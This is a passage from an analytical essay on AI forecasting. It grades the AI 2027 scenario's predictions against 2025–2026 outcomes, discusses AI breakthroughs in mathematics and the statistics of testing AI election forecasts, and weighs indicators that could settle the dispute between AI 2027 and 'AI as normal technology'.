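Discarding runs is a way to learn parameters from an outcome, but it can select only among histories the model can produce, which is a weakness when the structure is in doubt. If the model omits the real cause of the acceleration, the surviving runs will contain extreme parameter values that compensate for the omission, and their predictions may be wrong as soon as they go beyond the period the runs were chosen to match. A second data point gave some sign of this. When the forecasters also required a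 speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later, because the runs that had matched November alone typically showed faster growth.

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to both the parameters and the model as explanations for the failed prediction, but reached no strong conclusion. All the forecasters nevertheless came to expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Most of the methods in the table use evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent results would be.

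### Scoring AI 2027

A dated scenario allows a broader check than any one measurement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) treated 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. By December 2026 AGI was therefore not yet due, but the scenario's earlier predictions could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February 2026 that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July, and the August forecast gave 70 to 90%.

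| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast | about April 2027 | November 2026, on METR's central estimate |

The overall score depends on how one combines the measures. In February, grouping the predictions into categories gave 58 to 66%, while averaging them individually gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The baseline also matters. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the scenario's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph the team had circulated. The speed-up from AI looked well behind schedule in February, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate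 of how large it was when the scenario began.

Forecasters can be lenient when grading their own work, but these figures include several clear misses. Overall, the scenario predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but it was more accurate than most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

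A good score is mainly evidence about parameters. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the range moved to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both calculations estimate only when takeoff would happen, assuming it happens as the scenario describes. The 2025 predictions did not test whether automated research leads to strong AGI, or whether superintelligence removes the barriers to its own use.

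Forecasting success on one part of a causal chain may not carry over to the next. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that AI forecasters earned their reputation by extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and that this method works poorly for politics, the economy and culture. Nardo expects those areas to determine more of what happens from now on. If Nardo is right, the record of *AI 2027* is a good reason to trust its authors about benchmarks, but a weaker reason to trust them about governments.

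### New science before 2029

Occasionally both sides make the same wrong prediction. In their joint essay in Asterisk, they agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". AI had done so in mathematics by October 2026. That month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the proof in *The Mathocalypse*. According to a paper by Anthropic, one of its internal models found the core of a new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT without human input. The algorithm refuted a long-standing assumption that the problem takes exponential time.

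*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The prediction can be right only if "science" excludes mathematics. That is a defensible use of the word, but the essay did not make this exception.

Both sides made the prediction, so its failure does not directly favour either. It does show that both underestimated some kind of progress, which is a reason to keep some weight on models that neither side holds. Whether the results favour either side's model structure depends on why mathematics came first. A computer can check a proof in minutes, without a laboratory, patients or customers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of feedback predicts rapid progress in such fields, as happened with AlphaZero in chess. On the other hand, they thought there were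 few real-world tasks on which AI could far outperform people, and the *AI 2027* team can point out that finding a proof takes the kind of originality that many people expected AI to lack.

Evidence from experimental science would distinguish between the explanations better. If AI begins to make discoveries of similar importance in biology or materials without many more experiments than before, slow feedback will look like a weaker limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believe. If the discoveries stay in mathematics and programming for years, their account will look stronger.

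### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. This prediction is more useful as a test because the *AI 2027* team rejects the reasoning behind it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that the error no forecaster can remove is not fixed. Better polling or training would lower it for everyone, and AI could help with both. The prediction is therefore about the gap between AI and people with simple tools at the same date, so a general improvement in forecasts would not refute it.

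A small gap in accuracy between AI and human forecasters would take a long time to detect. Suppose each of many results has a true chance of 80%, and AI estimates 80% while a human team estimates 75%. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. AI's score would be better by 0.0025 on average, but the difference on a single question would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. It would take roughly a thousand independent questions to be reasonably sure that AI was ahead. Races held on the same day are not independent, because one polling error can affect them all, so a single national election could not settle which forecaster was more accurate, even with hundreds of seats.

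The prediction that AI will not gain a meaningful lead over skilled human forecasters is easier to refute than to confirm, because a large lead would become apparent much sooner than a small one. Both sides would need to agree beforehand on how big a lead counts as "meaningful". Todd's finding that superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress shows that skilled people can do poorly on an unfamiliar subject, but not that AI would have done better.

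### What became of the promised indicators

At the end of the joint essay, the two teams said they were working together on metrics to help distinguish their predicted futures before either arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor had already taken part in several attempts to agree on indicators, including one by the Golden Gate Institute for AI. They also planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for testing AI agents, into an early-warning system that would report when agents had crossed the ability thresholds needed to transform particular fields.

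That design suits a structural dispute because the two accounts differ over what happens after the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such abilities necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, and they accept that crossing the thresholds would make their claims about outside barriers much harder to defend. They would have to explain why those barriers didn't slow change if a field was transformed within months of AI becoming capable of transforming it, whereas *AI 2027* would have to explain a decade of little change, at least if the AI was as capable as the one it describes.

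In 2026 both sides published measurements. The AI Futures Project published gradings and forecast updates, and Kapoor's team published open-ended research tests. Their work now overlaps more than their original essays did, because both track how far AI can do AI research. METR's judgement tasks also measure something both sides care about.

The adoption half of the dispute has received less attention. One possible indicator is how long successive generations of AI take to spread through the same field. If hospitals took six years to adopt one diagnostic system and two years to adopt a far more capable successor, barriers would appear to be falling as capability rises, as *AI 2027* requires. But adoption could also speed up because hospitals learned from installing the first system or because regulators changed their rules. Comparing hospitals that adopted the earlier system with those that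 skipped it could help researchers estimate the effect of experience.

A reader of the joint essay proposed a test of the research half. Suppose that by 2027 AI does 60 to 70% of AI research tasks, including coding and experiments, while people still supply the new hypotheses. The reader asked the *AI 2027* team whether its short timelines also require AI to match people at proposing hypotheses. In the AI Futures Model, a plateau in research taste would slow takeoff even if AI wrote all the code. If that plateau lasted several years while computing power kept growing, it would count against the model's link between compute and taste. If taste instead kept rising without wider use of AI in the world, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that strong AGI requires such use.
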